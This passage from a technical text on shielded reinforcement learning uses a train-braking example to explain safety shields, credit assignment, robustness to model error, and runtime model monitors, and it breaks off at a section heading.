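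A list is no use if the network may output any acceleration. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) proposes mapping the network's whole output range onto the safe range instead. At 20 m/s with 260 m left, the safe accelerations run from −0.8 to −0.396 m/s². An output that normally means full power would give −0.396, and one that normally means coasting would give −0.55. The network has to learn that the same output has different effects at different distances. The paper's version also requires the two ranges to have the same midpoint. The train's ranges have different midpoints, and shrinking the safe range until they matched could exclude many safe actions, or in this case all of them.

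Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm and with policies that have finished training. However, the shield may replace an unsafe action with one the learner would have rated poorly. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

### One rejected action in the learner's memory

After each cycle, the learner stores the state, action, reward and next state, and trains on these records. Under a post-shield, the action the learner chose may differ from the one the plant executed, so the engineer has to decide which to credit for the result. This problem is known as *credit assignment*.

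Suppose the learner earns one point for each metre the train covers. At 20 m/s with 260 m left, the learner proposes full power, but the shield applies full braking instead. One second later, the train has covered 19.6 m and slowed to 19.2 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record such an event. The table applies them to this example, with a penalty of 10 points for a rejected proposal.

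| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Full power | 19.6 |
| With penalty | Full power | 9.6 |
| Safe action | Full braking | 19.6 |
| Both | Full power, and separately full braking | 9.6 and 19.6 |

The naive record pairs the rejected action with the safe outcome, as if full power had slowed the train. Proposing coasting, which the shield would also have rejected, would have produced the same reward and next state, so training does not distinguish between the rejected actions or discourage the learner from proposing them. This does not reduce safety while the shield stays on, and the record is in a sense correct, because proposing full power at 260 m in the shielded system does lead to braking. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the best policy may then include unsafe proposals. Without the shield, the same policy would drive the train past its stopping point.

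The naive record can also make learning harder. At 20 m/s, choosing full power accelerates the train when 283 m remain but results in braking when 282 m remain. A neural network tends to give similar estimates for similar states, so it will fit this jump poorly.

With a penalty, the learner can learn which proposals to avoid. If the shield projects commands onto the nearest safe value, the penalty can grow with the size of the correction. At 260 m, the shield would correct a proposal of 0.5 m/s² by about 0.9 m/s² and a proposal of −0.3 m/s² by about 0.1 m/s². From the difference in penalties, the learner would also learn which direction to change its output.

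The safe-action record describes the physics correctly, and Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action that the shield chose. But training on this record can go wrong with *on-policy* algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the stored actions come from the current policy. If the network gives full braking a probability of 1% and the shield brakes in every cycle near the stopping point, the record contains far more braking than the policy would have produced, which biases PPO's estimate of how to improve the policy. *Off-policy* algorithms such as DQN are designed to learn from actions chosen by another policy, so the safe-action record should suit them better.

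### When convergence proofs still apply

Some learning algorithms have been proved to eventually find the best policy in any finite MDP, given enough experience of every action. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still apply under a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. A pre-shield removes actions from some states of the original MDP, while a post-shield changes which next states some actions lead to.

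The argument holds under two conditions. First, the rule for replacing rejected actions must not change over time. It may be random, but its probabilities must stay fixed. Second, the learner must observe everything that the shield's decision depends on. The train's shield uses only distance and speed, which the learner observes anyway. The water tank's shield also counts the seconds since the valve last switched. If the learner doesn't observe this count, the same proposal at the same water level sometimes opens the valve and sometimes not, for no reason the learner can detect.

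Even when both conditions hold, the learner converges to the best policy that the shield permits. If the shield is too strict, it may rule out a better policy that is also safe.

The argument fails while the shield is changing, for example if it loosens during training. Suppose engineers first assume braking of 0.6 m/s² and raise it to 0.8 halfway through training. If the learner proposes full power at 20 m/s with 300 m left, the shield brakes before the change but allows the acceleration after it. The older records then describe an MDP that no longer exists. Once the shield stops changing, the proof applies again, provided the learner no longer trains on the old records.

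These proofs cover less in practice than they seem to, because PPO and DQN with neural networks have no general convergence guarantee even without a shield.

### Effects on learning speed and performance

The first experiments were encouraging. In the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, learners with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much faster. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations and left learning performance unchanged. In a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path. The penalised learners found worse ones, so penalties can also hurt performance.

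Könighofer and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 with masked PPO, averaged over five runs. A simulated drone had to deliver packages while a second drone tried to collide with it. The shielded learner reached roughly the same reward as the unshielded one in a fraction of the time, because it did not have to learn to avoid the other drone. In a second test, wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% over 20 steps led to faster learning and a higher reward than no shield or a zero-risk shield, which forced the drone to take a long detour around a building.

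In all these tests, the shield contained a model of the dangers that the unshielded learner had to discover, so some speed-up is to be expected. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that shielding can slow learning, since visits to unsafe states can help a learner to generalise.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate published comparisons of safe and unshielded learners from the original code, and found that the set-ups favoured the safe methods. Some gave only the safe learners easier starting states. Others made the unshielded learners continue after crashes that no real vehicle could recover from, or tuned only the safe method's settings. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

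Two larger studies compared the options under more equal conditions. Krasowski and colleagues trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each to balance a pendulum and to stabilize a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. All their shields used the same set of safe states. The shielded learners never violated the safety limits, but the unshielded ones still did after their rewards had levelled off.

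On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned a higher average reward than projection or masking, and the shield intervened much less often than with projection. This is probably partly because projection moves every rejected action to the edge of the safe set, so the learner tries edge actions far more often than others. Masking may also have done poorly because of the same-midpoint requirement, which makes the shield stricter. But in work on power systems that Krasowski and colleagues review, Ceusters and colleagues found that a fallback controller did better than random replacement.

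Of the four records, the one with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Storing the safe action helped with projection but made replacement worse. Shielded learners with a penalty received more reward than the average unshielded learner. However, the quadrotor's reward measured only its distance from the target state and its control effort, so the unshielded learners had no penalty to learn from.

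Hamilton and colleagues included that missing comparison. They trained 880 agents with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that encourages varied actions. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to get within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit fell as it approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m.

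The unshielded learner with a penalty for violations was consistently among the best across all tasks. The shielded learner with a penalty for interventions came second overall and often did better with PPO. For training in a simulator, where violations do no harm, these results favor using a penalty and adding the shield later, but a learner that trains on a real train needs the shield from the start.

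Hamilton and colleagues also found that training needed fewer samples to reach a high reward with shields that switch to a fallback at the last moment than with shields that correct commands using barrier functions. They attribute this to the learner's greater freedom to explore before the fallback takes over. The finding agrees with the quadrotor result, where replacement did better than projection. Their claim that on-policy algorithms benefit more from shields has weaker support, because SAC almost never docked, with or without a shield, and the docking rewards were chosen with PPO in mind.

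A newer experiment gives some evidence for training with a shield. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller learns both its commands and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits save communication. Training without the shield and its penalty shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart that balances a pole. On the cart, a measure of the position error also rose from 2.95 to 5.81. But the experiment removed the shield and the penalty together, so it cannot show which of the two helped. The results of Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the penalty may account for much of the effect.

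### Running without the shield

Hamilton and colleagues tested every finished agent 100 times with the shield and 100 times without it. They call an agent dependent if it needs the shield to be safe and successful.

In one set of two-dimensional docking tests, the shield simulated its fallback controller to decide when to intervene. PPO agents trained with this shield and no penalty for interventions docked in 92% of runs with the shield and 34% without it. Agents trained with the penalty docked in 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, the penalised agents did as well without the shield (92%) as with it (89%). On the pendulum, agents succeeded in 100% of runs with or without the shield. Dependence on the shield also varied between agents that differed only in their random seed, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a shield always carries a risk of dependence but does not always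 cause it.

The success rate alone can hide the problem. The next table shows results for PPO agents in the same docking task with a shield that used a precomputed safe set.

| Training | Success with shield | Success without | Interventions per run with shield | Violations per run without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
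| Shield, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Shield, safe action stored | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

The agents trained with a shield and no penalty learned to fly too fast and rely on the shield to slow them down. The shield intervened in 242 of their 349 steps, or 69%. They succeeded almost as often without the shield, but broke the speed limit in about two thirds of their steps. For agents trained with a penalty, the shield intervened in about 0.15% of steps. These agents took twice as long to dock because they kept to the speed limit.

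The last row shows that PPO can fail when trained with the safe-action record. The shield intervened in practically every step, and no run succeeded. There were few violations without the shield only because those runs lasted 18 steps on average. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way needed 28 interventions in 200 steps, and without the shield they stayed within the safety limit for only 65 steps on average.

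A high intervention rate therefore means that the fallback often controls the system in place of the learned controller. *Learning When to Act* tested one variant in which the controller could not choose its own waiting time. On the pendulum, the shield intervened in 80.6% of steps, so the system had in effect become a conventional linear controller.

A low rate does not prove that the shield is unnecessary. On the pendulum, SAC agents trained with a shield and no penalty triggered 37 interventions in 1,000 test runs. The published averages imply that one run in 1,000 failed when these agents ran without the shield. An engineer who tested such an agent 100 times without the shield would probably have seen no failure.

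A controller's dependence on its shield does not break the guarantee if the shield stays on permanently. But a dependent controller spends much of its time at the edge of the safe envelope, with little margin for model error. Engineers can check for dependence by logging the shield's interventions and by running the controller without the shield in a simulator. Hamilton and colleagues tested only one penalty size per task, so it is still unclear how large the penalty should be.

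### A shielding library for standard learning tools

Until recently, anyone who wanted to try shielded learning had to write much of the software themselves. Tempest, a program that computes shields for probabilistic models, produced a lookup table that users had to connect to their own training code. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection through Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments.

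The user supplies a model in the language of the model checker PRISM, a safety property and a risk threshold. A typical property is the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, with a threshold of 5%. Before training, TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state of the model. During training, a *wrapper*, code placed around the environment, applies the shield. The pre-shield wrapper provides a mask for algorithms that accept one. If no action meets the threshold, the mask allows only the least risky ones. The post-shield wrapper works with any algorithm and replaces unsafe actions using a rule the user chooses, such as always braking or taking the safest action.

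The user must also write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The guarantee depends on this function as much as on the model. If it rounded a distance of 264 m up to 270 m, the shield would look up a state in which the train has more room than it really has.

Pranger and Könighofer also provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and other moving agents. The software generates the PRISM model of each world automatically, so these worlds need no translation function.

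They tested the library on two of these worlds, with five runs per setting. In the first, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents earned a high reward early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal fairly well but had accidents throughout training. In the second world, a patrolling opponent tried to catch the agent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

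These are demonstrations on small grids, and the unshielded agents had no access to the model. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for robotics simulators. For now, an engineer building a shield for a real train would have to write the model, divide distance and speed into finitely many states, and justify both.

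## How much model error the guarantee survives

Suppose the example train's brakes deliver 0.72 m/s² instead of the 0.8 m/s² in the shield's model, a shortfall of 10%. At 20 m/s with 282.9 m left, the learned controller proposes full power. The monitor accepts the proposal because 282.9 m is exactly the distance its formula requires. A second later the train is moving at 20.5 m/s with 262.7 m left, and the shield applies full braking from then on. At 0.72 m/s² the train takes 291.8 m to stop, so it needed 312.1 m when the monitor accepted the proposal. It passes the stopping point at 6.5 m/s and comes to rest 29.2 m beyond it.

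The shield worked as designed and the proof is still valid, but its induction applies to the real train only if the model includes the train's actual movement. Under full braking, the model includes only a deceleration of 0.8 m/s². The real train slows at a different rate, so the theorem does not apply to it.

In the model, the sum x + v²/2B stays constant under full braking. With the weak brakes it grows at the rate v(1 − 0.72/0.8) = 0.1v, so the train loses 10 cm of margin for every metre it travels. Over 291.8 m of braking, this adds up to the 29.2 m overrun.

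A train with some margin can tolerate a small error. With 260 m left at 20 m/s, the margin is 10 m, and the train stops in time if its brakes deliver at least 0.77 m/s², about 4% below the modeled value. At the edge of the envelope, any shortfall causes an overrun. A model monitor might detect the weak brakes after a second of braking, but a train with no margin would already have left the envelope.

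### Which errors a margin can cover

A margin can cover an error in a parameter if engineers know how large the error may be. A fixed distance is a poor margin because the extra stopping distance caused by weak brakes grows with the square of the speed. The 29.2 m that would have saved the train at 20 m/s would not be enough at 30 m/s, where the same brakes cause an overrun of 64.6 m. Using the pessimistic braking rate in the formula gives the right margin at every speed.

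Delay also adds to stopping distance. If a train with no margin is travelling at 20.5 m/s and coasts for a second before its brakes respond, it overruns by 20.5 m. A margin covers this if the delay has an upper limit. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) tested delay on six simulated vehicles that had to swap positions without colliding. Each vehicle's acceleration lagged behind its command, which had never happened in training. A shield trained against bounded disturbances remained competitive at moderate lag but deteriorated sharply as the lag grew.

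Unmodelled dynamics are harder to cover because they can depend on things that the model's state leaves out. For example, a load swinging on a rope under a drone pulls in a direction that depends on the swing. Engineers can treat the pull as an unknown force with an upper limit and add a margin that covers any force within that limit. But they have to anticipate the effect or happen to choose a limit large enough to include it. No margin helps if the effect disables the fallback, as when a blocked brake pipe leaves a train with no brakes.

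Other agents can also exceed their assumed limits, and a margin protects against this only if they are slow enough or give up soon enough. In simulation, So and colleagues placed a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s in a crowd of five agents that normally moved at 0.9 m/s. In open space, an agent that fast could always catch the robot if it kept trying, so no envelope would protect against it. The researchers therefore tested only brief pushes toward the robot.

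They also tested a four-legged robot that had to avoid a small drone. In the model, the drone flew straight at constant speed, but the real drone turned toward the robot at random moments. In one recorded turn, the robot collided with the drone when it used a standard Hamilton-Jacobi shield but avoided it when it used the researchers' shield.

A margin usually cannot make up for a wrong safety requirement. The train's requirement, x ≤ e, does not limit speed, so even with a larger stopping margin, the shield would let the train take a sharp curve fast enough to derail. Könighofer and colleagues note more generally that a shield will not keep the system out of a dangerous state that the model labels as harmless. A margin can help when only a number in the requirement is wrong. If the track map might place the stopping point up to 5 m too far along the line, an extra 5 m of margin covers the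 error.

Errors in the measured state are a separate problem, since the shield can then check actions from the wrong state even if the plant follows the model perfectly.

### Worst-case parameters and disturbance bounds

The simplest robust design adds more possible movements to the model. If engineers know that the brakes deliver between 0.72 and 0.8 m/s², they can include every rate in that range and prove the train safe for all of them. The lowest rate gives the longest stopping distance, so the guard for full power becomes the old formula with B = 0.72. At 20 m/s it requires 312.1 m of track instead of 282.9 m. The extra 29.2 m is exactly the overrun that the new guard prevents when the brakes are at their weakest.

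If the brakes actually deliver the full 0.8 m/s², the train gains about 11 cm of margin for every metre it brakes. The shield can soon return control to the learned controller, which can use the extra track to move closer to the stopping point. The pessimistic model therefore makes the train slow down earlier but does not force it to stop 29 m short.

A *disturbance bound* covers more causes of model error at once. If an unknown force can change the train's acceleration by up to 0.08 m/s² in either direction, the train may also speed up faster than commanded, so the guard requires 314.4 m. The additional 2.3 m covers slopes and tailwinds that push the train during the second of full power.

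Such a bound allows the disturbance to act at full strength forever, which is too cautious if strong disturbances are always short. Suppose a patch of wet leaves halves the braking to 0.4 m/s² for three seconds. A shield that assumes 0.4 m/s² throughout must allow 525 m for stopping from 20.5 m/s, twice the normal distance. But the train loses at most 1.2 m/s of braking to the patch (0.4 × 3). Even if it lost all of this at the start, it would stop in 294 m, the normal distance from 21.7 m/s.

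The shield by So and colleagues is based on this idea. For each state, they define a *least-effort adversarial potential*, the smallest total disturbance that causes a failure while the fallback is in control. For the train, if disturbance is measured as braking lost in m/s, the potential is √(2B(e − x)) − v. With 300 m left at 20 m/s, it is 1.9 m/s. Their simplest shield lets the learned controller act while the potential exceeds a chosen budget and switches to the fallback otherwise. They prove that the system stays safe if the total disturbance over the whole run is smaller than the budget.

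This works better for gusts and slippery patches than for permanent faults. Brakes that are always 10% weak use up 2.3 m/s of the budget in a single stop from 20.5 m/s, and a long journey can exhaust any fixed budget. For complex robots, a neural network has to estimate the potential. As So and colleagues acknowledge, their proofs cover the exact potential and do not automatically extend to the estimate.

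### Robust barrier functions and input-to-state safety

A *robust barrier function* must satisfy the barrier condition, ḣ ≥ −αh, for every disturbance within the bounds. For the train, h = e − x − v²/2B, and a disturbance of 0.08 m/s² can lower ḣ by 0.1v. If engineers subtract this amount from ḣ in the old condition, the brakes cannot always meet the new one. At h = 0 the condition requires that h not fall, but under the worst disturbance h falls at the rate 0.1v even with full braking.

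They need a new function, the same formula with 0.72 in place of 0.8. With that function, full braking meets the condition in every state where h is at least zero. In more complicated systems a suitable function is harder to find. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the set certified by a robust barrier function is often smaller than the largest set that could be kept safe.

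*Input-to-state safety* is a weaker guarantee, under which a bounded error leads to a bounded violation. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) defines it using an enlarged safe set. If the disturbance never exceeds δ, a system that starts in the enlarged set stays there. The enlarged set grows with δ and equals the original safe set when δ is zero.

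The table gives the worst overrun, in metres, for a train with the weak brakes that still uses the shield built for 0.8 m/s². The train accelerates for one last second from 20 m/s.

| Missing braking | Real braking | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² | 0 m |
| 0.04 m/s² | 0.76 m/s² | 13.8 m |
| 0.08 m/s² | 0.72 m/s² | 29.2 m |
| 0.4 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² | 262.7 m |
| 0.8 m/s² | 0 m/s² | No limit |

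Doubling a small model error slightly more than doubles the overrun, but the effect of doubling becomes much larger as the error grows. These figures hold only up to 20 m/s, so a bound for the whole railway needs a top speed.

A bound on the violation is useful if engineers can make the violation harmless. For example, they could set the shield's stopping point 29.2 m before the real one, so that a train braking at 0.72 m/s² would overrun only the shield's point. *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports an experiment with such a margin, using a ground robot among randomly placed obstacles. The barrier function occasionally fell slightly below zero because of model errors and noisy measurements, but a small buffer zone around the obstacles prevented collisions.

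*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested an input-to-state safe shield on a humanoid robot that weighed 102 kg, while the shield's model assumed 96 kg. The robot balanced on one leg and avoided obstacles under remote control. This shows that such a shield can run on a complex machine with a 6% error in the modeled mass, but a heavier load could have a quite different effect.

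### Shields for uncertain probabilities

Probabilistic shields also depend on the accuracy of the probabilities in their models. If the model puts the probability of a gust at 5% and the real figure is 8%, the shield underestimates every risk that involves a gust. Engineers usually estimate such probabilities from data, so some error is inevitable.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range by using a *robust MDP*, in which every action has a set of possible probability distributions over the next states. The shield calculates risks assuming the worst distribution in each set.

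To obtain the sets, the researchers try every action in every state many times in a simulator and count how often each next state follows. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, turns each count into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. They set that confidence so that all the ranges hold at once with at least 95% probability.

The shield also keeps track of the risk that the agent may still take, which prevents the accumulation seen in the four-step example.

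The agent proposes an action and also chooses how to divide the remaining risk among the possible next states. In the coin-toss example, it must assign its 50% to either heads or tails before the coin lands. This commitment gives the shield information it lacked in Heck and colleagues' impossibility proof.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie in the sets, every policy that the shield permits keeps the total risk within the limit, both during and after training. Because the sets come from samples, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. They also prove that the shield permits every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the sets, if it calculates the minimum risks exactly and the simplified model used for safety keeps enough detail.

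The guarantee holds only if the safety-relevant part of the world has finitely many states and the researchers can sample every action in each of them. They must also know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Without this knowledge, no number of samples can rule out an event that has never occurred. The ranges also describe only the system that produced the samples, so the 95% guarantee does not carry over if the real train has worse brakes than the simulator or if its brakes wear out later.

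The tests covered two versions each of three small tasks: managing a video buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, and Pacman. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state and compared the robust shields with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. That shield often exceeded the permitted risk with small and moderate samples, although it frequently earned a high reward. The robust shields stayed within the limit. They earned less with few samples, but with many they came close to the reward of a shield built from the true probabilities.

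These results support the theory, but each evaluation used only 15 episodes. An agent with a 5% risk of violation per episode has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without one, so the main support for the strict limits is the proof. The method also needs a lot of data. The Pacman model has 4,624 states, so the largest sample size requires more than 90 million simulated steps even if each state has only one action.

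### When the margin leaves no safe action

Every margin removes states and actions from the envelope. The next table shows how the train's envelope shrinks as engineers assume weaker brakes.

| Assumed braking | Track needed before full power at 20 m/s | Highest speed allowed with 300 m left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s² | 282.9 m | 21.9 m/s |
| 0.72 m/s² | 312.1 m | 20.8 m/s |
| 0.6 m/s² | 370.5 m | 19.0 m/s |
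| 0.4 m/s² | 545.6 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 0.2 m/s² | 1,070.9 m | 11.0 m/s |
| 0.1 m/s² | 2,121.5 m | 7.7 m/s |

If the assumed braking rate is zero, only a standing train is safe, and it is never allowed to move. If the assumed disturbance is stronger than the brakes, even a standing train might roll past the stopping point, so the envelope is empty.

A particular train runs out of safe actions much earlier. At 20 m/s with 300 m left, it is inside the envelope for braking at 0.72 m/s² but outside the one for 0.6 m/s², where it would need 333 m to stop. No action is then provably safe, and even full braking may not stop the train in time. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield can exist without a safe action, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement if possible. Engineers can also look for better data to justify a smaller margin.

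Uncertain probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose a robust MDP has 10,000 transitions and a flight takes 100 steps, each with a possible crash that never occurred in 1,000 samples. To be 95% sure that all the ranges hold together, the shield must allow for a crash probability of up to 1.3% per step, or 72% per flight. The probability per flight falls to 6.2% with 20,000 samples and drops below 5% with just over 25,000. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had this problem in a version of Pacman with unreliable controls, where the ranges from small samples were too wide for any shield to meet the limit.

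*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) includes the margin in the barrier condition. The model's predicted h for the next step, minus a margin c, must be at least a fixed fraction of the present h. Weak brakes reduce the train's margin by about 2 m in a second of braking from 20 m/s, so c would have to be at least 2 m at that speed. But at h = 0, even full braking leaves the predicted value at zero, so no command satisfies the condition. The engineer has to define what the controller does in that case.

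*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a drone descending through five narrow gates with a payload that added 30% to its mass, while the wind reversed three times. Three of the shields tested estimated the disturbance in flight. When one of these shields found no command that met all its conditions, the software sent the unshielded command instead. Every collision in runs that used these shields followed such a failure near an obstacle.

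The same experiment included a shield with a safety margin for the worst-case wind and drag. In runs from 26 starting positions, it kept the drone safe every time but never got it to the goal. The drone always climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and did not return. A shield given the true wind and payload brought the drone safely to the goal in all 26 runs, so a safe route existed. The worst-case margin may not be the only reason for the failure, because this shield apparently lacked a second condition that let the other shields steer the drone sideways around obstacles.

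In their simulated crowd, So and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Shields with small disturbance bounds gave too little protection, while those with large bounds kept the robot from making progress.

### Tests with a deliberately wrong model

Al-Sunni and colleagues also tested shields on a real drone, a small Crazyflie 2.1. It had to fly past a cylindrical obstacle to a goal while a fan pushed it toward the obstacle. One shield used a fixed model without wind, and the other kept adjusting its model to recent measurements. The drone flew the route eight times with each shield. It entered the forbidden zone in six flights with the fixed model and in none with the adjusted model.

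In a second test, the drone had to hover beside the obstacle in the wind. With the fixed model, it crashed into the obstacle after about eight seconds. With a swinging load on a rope instead of the fan, the fixed-model shield also failed to keep the drone out of the forbidden zone.

The difference between six violations and none is unlikely to be due to chance, but eight clean flights are still compatible with a violation rate of up to 31% (at 95% confidence). The researchers did not fly a shield with a fixed allowance for wind, so the experiment shows what happens without a margin but not how large a margin would have been enough. The shield also supervised a conventional linear controller, and a learned one might spend more time near the edge, where wind does the most harm.

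*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a planner with and without a shield on 16 obstacle layouts at 4 m/s. It lowered the plant's friction from 1.0 to 0.85 and then to 0.70 while leaving all the models unchanged.

| Friction | Unsafe layouts, planner alone | Unsafe layouts, with shield | Goals reached, planner alone | Goals reached, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
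| 0.85 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 0.70 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The shield remained useful with a 30% friction error, although it no longer prevented every violation. With so few layouts, the safety difference at the lower friction might be due to chance (p = 0.07).

*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) simulates a drone whose dynamics and actuator strength differ from those in its model. The drone hit an obstacle with two non-robust shields but avoided it with the robust ones.

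Shields sometimes hold well beyond the limits they were built for. *MAGICS* (2024) trained two neural safety controllers for a four-legged robot against pulls of up to 50 newtons, then tested them by having a person tug the real robot from different angles. One controller kept the robot on its feet for the full 25 seconds, with pulls that peaked above 120 newtons, while the other failed at a lower peak. Both had trained against the same limit, so the limit alone did not determine how much force the robot could withstand. The test was the only evidence of how the controllers would handle pulls above 50 newtons.

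## Detecting at runtime that the model is wrong

A margin covers only errors that engineers expected and could bound. The shield can detect other errors from the sensor readings it already receives. At the end of each control cycle, it has the previous state, the command and the new state, which is all a model monitor needs.

### Comparing the last movement with the equations

The train's equations of motion have a simple solution, so its monitor is a short formula. With t for the time since the last decision and plus signs for the new readings, the movement fits the model if

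```
0 ≤ t ≤ T  ∧  v ≥ 0  ∧  v⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  v⁺ = v + at  ∧  x⁺ = x + vt + at²/2
```

After one second of full braking from 20 m/s, the train should have covered 19.6 m and slowed to 19.2 m/s. If it is still moving at 19.28 m/s, the brakes delivered only 0.72 m/s², and the formula is false.

KeYmaera X derives such formulas from the model by the same method as controller monitors. Deriving them by hand is error-prone, as Mitsch and Platzer show in *ModelPlex* with a water tank. The model resets its clock with t := 0, and the clock then runs until the next decision. The correct condition is therefore that t lies between 0 and the length of a cycle, but someone looking only at the reset might write t = 0. Conditions after the & sign apply throughout the movement, so the monitor has to test them in both the old state and the new one.

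A correctly derived monitor also keeps the model's oddities, such as the rule that no time can pass while a standing train keeps its brakes on. A real train that waits at a platform with its brakes on makes a transition the model doesn't contain, so the monitor raises an alarm. The engineer has to add this case to the model before the monitor is usable.

Mitsch and Platzer reject the simpler options of monitoring the safety requirement or the invariant because the alarm would come too late. Comparing transitions can give an earlier warning. If the train brakes at 20 m/s with 600 m left, the monitor can detect weak brakes while the invariant still holds with about 350 m to spare.

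### Noise, tolerances and slow drift

Real sensor readings almost never satisfy an equation exactly, so a monitor that required exact equality would raise an alarm in practically every cycle, even on a train with perfect brakes. A reading of 19.21 m/s instead of 19.20 m/s would be enough to trigger it.

The monitor needs a tolerance for differences between measured and predicted speed. Suppose that on a healthy train these differences follow a normal distribution and are independent from cycle to cycle. With one check per second, a tolerance of three standard deviations causes a false alarm about every six minutes. A tolerance of five standard deviations reduces this to one in 20 days, but allows larger faults to go undetected.

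In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) derive the tolerance from the model. Their monitor checks whether some disturbance within its bounds and some true state within the sensor's error could together have produced the readings. KeYmaera X solves this problem symbolically beforehand, so the monitor only does arithmetic at runtime. They prove that every transition that passes the check preserves the invariant, provided that the sensors stay within their stated error and the controller chooses actions that are safe for every true state compatible with the reading.

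Such a monitor can miss large braking faults. If the train's speedometer is accurate to within 0.1 m/s, two readings taken one second apart under full braking at the modelled rate of 0.8 m/s² can differ by 0.6 to 1.0 m/s. Brakes that deliver only 0.72 m/s² will usually produce readings in that range. The monitor is guaranteed to detect a fault within one cycle only if the brakes deliver less than 0.4 m/s², half the modelled rate.

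Small deviations can also add up unnoticed, because each check compares only the latest two readings. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with an aircraft that must avoid another one, which is assumed to fly at constant speed. The speed sensor has an error of up to 0.1 units, so the monitor accepts any change of up to 0.2 between two readings. The other aircraft's speed drifts for two steps without being detected, and the monitor raises an alarm only when the reading changes by more than 0.2 in a single step.

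Their remedy is to keep an interval of true values that fit all the readings so far. Each new reading can narrow the interval, and if no value is left, the model is wrong. For the train with brakes of 0.72 m/s², the gap between the modelled and real speeds grows by 0.08 m/s every second, so this monitor raises an alarm within six seconds of full braking. In six seconds the train covers 107 m and loses 10.7 m of margin.

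### Justified Speculative Control

Mitsch and Platzer respond to an alarm by switching to a verified fallback. Fulton and Platzer chose a different response in their 2018 algorithm, Justified Speculative Control, which removes the restrictions on the learner. In each cycle, it works as follows:

```
if the model monitor accepts the last transition:
    the learner chooses among actions that pass the controller monitor
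otherwise:
    the learner chooses among all actions
execute the action, observe the new state and reward, update the learner
```

The monitor accepts at the start because there is no earlier movement to check. The algorithm works with any learning method that chooses actions and updates itself from the results.

The safety theorem covers only accurately modelled environments. In these, an exact monitor accepts every transition, so the learner's choice of actions stays restricted and the safety proof for the model applies throughout. The theorem gives no guarantee after a genuine alarm.

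Fulton and Platzer free the learner from the list of permitted actions when observations contradict the model. The list comes from the model, so it is no longer justified, and the learner may have found out more about the real environment than the model contains. For example, if a car's model leaves out traffic behind it and a lorry is about to run into the car, the best action may be to accelerate, which the controller monitor might forbid.

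The same rule would be dangerous for the train. If the monitor detects weak brakes, the learner becomes free to choose full power. A model with the wrong braking rate still correctly predicts that braking slows the train, but the algorithm discards this prediction along with the wrong rate.

False alarms are also more dangerous with Justified Speculative Control than with a fallback. A bad reading can make a shield brake, which is uncomfortable for the passengers, but it makes Justified Speculative Control lift the restrictions on a train that works exactly as modelled.

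The restrictions return as soon as a transition fits the model again. But the system may have left the envelope in the meantime, and the monitor checks only the latest transition, so passing that check does not restore the guarantee.

### The cruise-control experiments

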